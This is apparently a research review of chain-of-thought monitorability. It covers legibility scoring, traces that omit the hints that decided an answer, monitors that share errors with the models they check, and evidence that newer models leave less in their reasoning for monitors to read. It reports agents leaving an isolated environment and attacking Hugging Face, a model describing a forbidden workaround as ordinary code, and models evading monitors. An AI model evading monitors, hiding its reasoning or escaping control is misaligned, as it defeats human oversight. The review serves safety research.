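| Best | Weakly | Weakly | GPT-4o's hard-to-read codes | Mostly harms: the best readers are copies of the sender |
| Yes | No | No | KV cache passed between copies | Harms: nobody outside the exchange can read it directly |

A person can check a sample of the monitor's verdicts against the text unless the text is garbled, in which case they can only compare the verdicts with another model's or with what the agents did next.

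### Scoring legibility for people

Developers who want to keep a model's reasoning readable need a way to notice when it becomes unreadable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scales, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is how easily a person with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning trace unaided. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the model's answer appears in the trace.

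Their examples use a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, where the task is to find the hypotenuse:

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras's theorem and works through to √25 = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Contains the same full reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| Works from √(3² + 4²) to 5 without mentioning the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only computes √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |
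| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to difficult questions. A model may work out the answer to an easy question internally and write a justification afterwards. If it gets a question wrong, a confused trace may reflect a lack of ability more than a lack of legibility.

A model does the scoring, given the question, the trace and the scale definitions. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and then with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

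| Model | Legibility (Pro / Flash) | Coverage (Pro / Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 / 99.7 | 99.4 / 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 / 99.9 | 97.9 / 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 / 99.6 | 96.7 / 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 / 97.8 | 98.1 / 97.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 / 93.6 | 95.3 / 94.0 |

Illegible reasoning was rare in this test. No trace scored below 2 for legibility, and the weaker ones were mostly repetitive or convoluted. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. But the test used benchmark questions, and Emmons and colleagues accept that their scores may overestimate how monitorable models are in other settings. They cite earlier work by Schoen and colleagues that found traces in a non-standard style.

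A model judge may also understand what a person would not. It is told to imagine an unaided human reader, but it can rely only on its own comprehension. A judge that sees at once why 7¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 may not notice that the trace skipped the explanation. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability implicitly determines which steps a trace can omit and still get full marks for coverage. Flash gave DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 lower scores, which is consistent with a stronger judge filling in more for itself, although the differences are small. Both judges are Gemini models, so swapping them can't rule out a bias shared by the whole family.

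GPT-OSS-120B's traces received near-perfect scores from a strong judge, but its mathematics traces were among the least useful to weak receivers. People in the study by Pal and colleagues also rated the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's traces well below DAPO's for clarity. These results don't strictly conflict, because the questions and measures were different, but they suggest that a high score from a strong judge is poor evidence that weaker readers will find a trace clear or useful.

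Emmons and colleagues checked the judge by deliberately damaging good traces, for example by encoding them or removing an important step, and confirming that the relevant score fell. They also wrote test cases for one chemistry problem and adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched their own. Neither check measured how well ordinary readers could follow the models' traces. A more direct test would give people a trace and ask them to finish the problem or find a planted mistake, much as the cloze test did for Dutch and Afrikaans.

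Emmons and colleagues advise against training models on these scores, since a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more readable. They also describe human readability as a lower bound on monitorability in general, because an AI monitor might follow reasoning that people can't. They leave that possibility, which is the second row of the first table, to future work.

### Readable text can leave things out

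A trace can get full marks on both scales and still omit what decided the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. A trace that argues well for option C gives a person every step needed to reach C, even if the model chose C because of the hint.

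The low percentages may overstate the problem. The same article cites later work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed because they didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Still, a monitor that understands every sentence of a trace can only judge what the trace contains. It also needs knowledge of the subject, as Roytburg and colleagues found when transfer utility no longer predicted a weak monitor's precision on science questions.

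### Monitors that make the same mistakes

The model best able to interpret another model's output may be poor at catching errors in it. In the tests with invented codes, copies of a model understood each other better than different models did. But a copy has also learned the same falsehoods, and it will tend to accept an error it would have made itself.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 80 right. A monitor answers the same questions, also gets 80 right, and flags every answer from the agent that differs from its own. It misses an error only when both choose the same wrong option.

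| Number of questions | Unrelated mistakes | Related mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Agent right, monitor wrong (false alarm) | 16 | 10 |
| Agent wrong, monitor gives a different answer (error caught) | 18.7 | 10 |
| Both choose the same wrong option (error missed) | 1.3 | 10 |

The related monitor misses half of the agent's 20 errors, while the unrelated monitor misses about one in fifteen. The related monitor still looks better in everyday use because it raises fewer false alarms. Both have the same accuracy, so a benchmark score would not distinguish them.

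Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this kind of similarity with a score called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

observed agreement = Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o), summed over the options o and averaged over the questions

chance agreement = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

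Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give option o, p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give the correct option, and m is the number of options. If the models in the example put all their probability on one option, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. The unrelated pair agrees on 65.3 per cent of the questions, so its CAPA is 0. The related pair agrees on 80 per cent, so its CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42.

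An older measure, error consistency, counts any question that both models get wrong as agreement, so two models that were always wrong in different ways would get a perfect score. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. This suits oversight better, because a monitor that gives a different wrong answer from the model it checks still flags a problem.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, which are all transformers but differ in developer, tokenizer and training data. The judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. The researchers measured similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

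Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects ability, since good models resemble other good models. After controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, all still statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent.

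Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. The cause may simply be shared mistakes rather than a preference, since a judge with no solution to consult has to use its own knowledge and will approve the mistakes it shares. Goel and colleagues note that their study is correlational. To establish a cause, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

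Differences between models helped in training too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two had been less alike (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). A weaker supervisor can also contribute knowledge of its own. The smaller models correctly answered some questions that the larger ones got wrong even after training on correct answers. When the larger models were trained on the smaller ones' answers instead, they got 42.2 per cent of those questions right.

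Choosing a monitor from another developer may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and harder questions explained little of the trend. A preliminary analysis suggested that alternative designs such as Mamba, a state-space model, might not add enough variety. These results come from multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025, so they don't measure how similar current agents' mistakes are on long tasks.

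### When the reasoning made a monitor worse

A model monitoring a closely related model can miss more violations when it also sees that model's reasoning. Exame reports that, in a recent test, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra review simulated records in which the older GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also received the full reasoning.

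AISI warns that models from one family may have the same blind spots. Shared blind spots could contribute to the result but can't fully explain it, because the two models were equally related in both conditions. The reasoning may have contained a plausible excuse for an action that looked suspicious by itself. That excuse might also have misled a model from another family.

Exame adds that OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. OpenAI had also temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI believes this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A more informative test would give the same records to monitors from several model families, with and without the reasoning, and report false alarms as well as missed violations. In other experiments that Exame mentions, reading the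 reasoning trace helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

### Monitorability in late 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The measurements are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A monitor answered questions about what each model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw the trace alone, the actions and final output alone, or both.

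When the monitor saw only the trace, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, many of them empty or nearly empty, which leave out evidence a monitor needs. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length. Astra's actions and outputs were easier to interpret than Sol's, partly because its final answers more often acknowledged a hint. But when the monitor saw the trace, actions and outputs together, it still generally did worse with Astra.

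Wording also played a small part. In one test with impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. It is still a legibility problem, because Astra's meaning is less clear even though every word is readable.

The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, so it read its own model's traces in one case and another model's in the other. A same-model advantage could explain some of Astra's lower score. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because Astra's traces often contained almost nothing to read and the same monitor did better with Astra's actions. A monitor from another developer would have made the comparison fairer.

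Astra has less need to write out its reasoning because it can solve harder problems without doing so. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes tests in which models solved mathematics problems with no written steps. Astra solved problems estimated to take a student who does well in competitions about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. A monitor cannot read steps that the agent never wrote, even if the two models are closely related.

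Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in adversarial tests. The commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as finding that Astra's successor was better at evading them in some tests.

OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that better language prediction before any reasoning training, along with some architecture changes, improves what models can do without a written reasoning trace. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what the trace contains. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of such control as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI reported a significant increase in it with Astra.

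Evidence from outside the company suggests the same trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) draw on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models and conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Whether agents should keep to readable language

Before these results, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued for readable reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, because a model that reasons in human language gives people a chance to notice an intention to misbehave. They describe the method as fragile and, like every other form of oversight, imperfect, and they ask developers to consider how design decisions affect it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one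 of the co-authors.

The argument became concrete with reports that part of Astra uses a looped transformer. This design sends each token through the same block of layers several times, instead of once as in an ordinary transformer, so more of the computation happens before the model writes anything. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found such designs can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

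Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI is also fairly confident that architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its traces. Looping might still help Astra solve problems without a trace, a separate ability that OpenAI's November study links to some architectural changes. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might go further and called for an industry standard with technical specifications.

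Efficiency is the main argument against keeping AI systems' messages and private reasoning in human language. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, begin with a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents switched from English to modem-like sounds after establishing that both were AI. Xie and Alanwar consider this reasonable because human speech carries about 39 bits per second in every language measured, a rate that suits human cognition, and machines have no such limit. They would keep language at a model's boundary but not as its internal representation, and they accept the resulting loss of auditability.

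The figure of 39 bits per second is a stronger argument against speech than against text, because models can exchange text much faster than anyone can read it aloud. Passing a KV cache can be faster still, but the audits of cache methods found little evidence that different models were using each other's content. Agents from different families would so far be giving up readability for a benefit that researchers have not yet established. Unfamiliar sounds are a lesser problem than a learned code, because a program can turn the sounds back into text if the protocol is public.

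Readability adds to computing costs even when agents communicate only in text. Инк, a Russian business magazine, describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long reasoning trace sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. Developers who serve millions of requests therefore have a financial reason to prefer the model that writes less.

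Despite these drawbacks, readable records have already been useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened. People needed to understand the records themselves, because another model's verdict would have been much weaker evidence.

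Developers could also monitor what they can't read. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes first check a model's activations, other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and human responders handle the alerts. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran the test, and the result doesn't show how well the probes would work without the readable reasoning.

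A compromise would let agents exchange internal states and keep a written log for people. The log would be useful only if it contained what the receiver acted on, but a sender could leave something out of a summary that looked accurate. Researchers could test the log by giving it to the receiver in place of the original message. If the receiver's behaviour changed, the log was missing something or the receiver couldn't use it in that form. If the behaviour stayed the same on tasks the receiver couldn't do alone, people would have better grounds for relying on the log.
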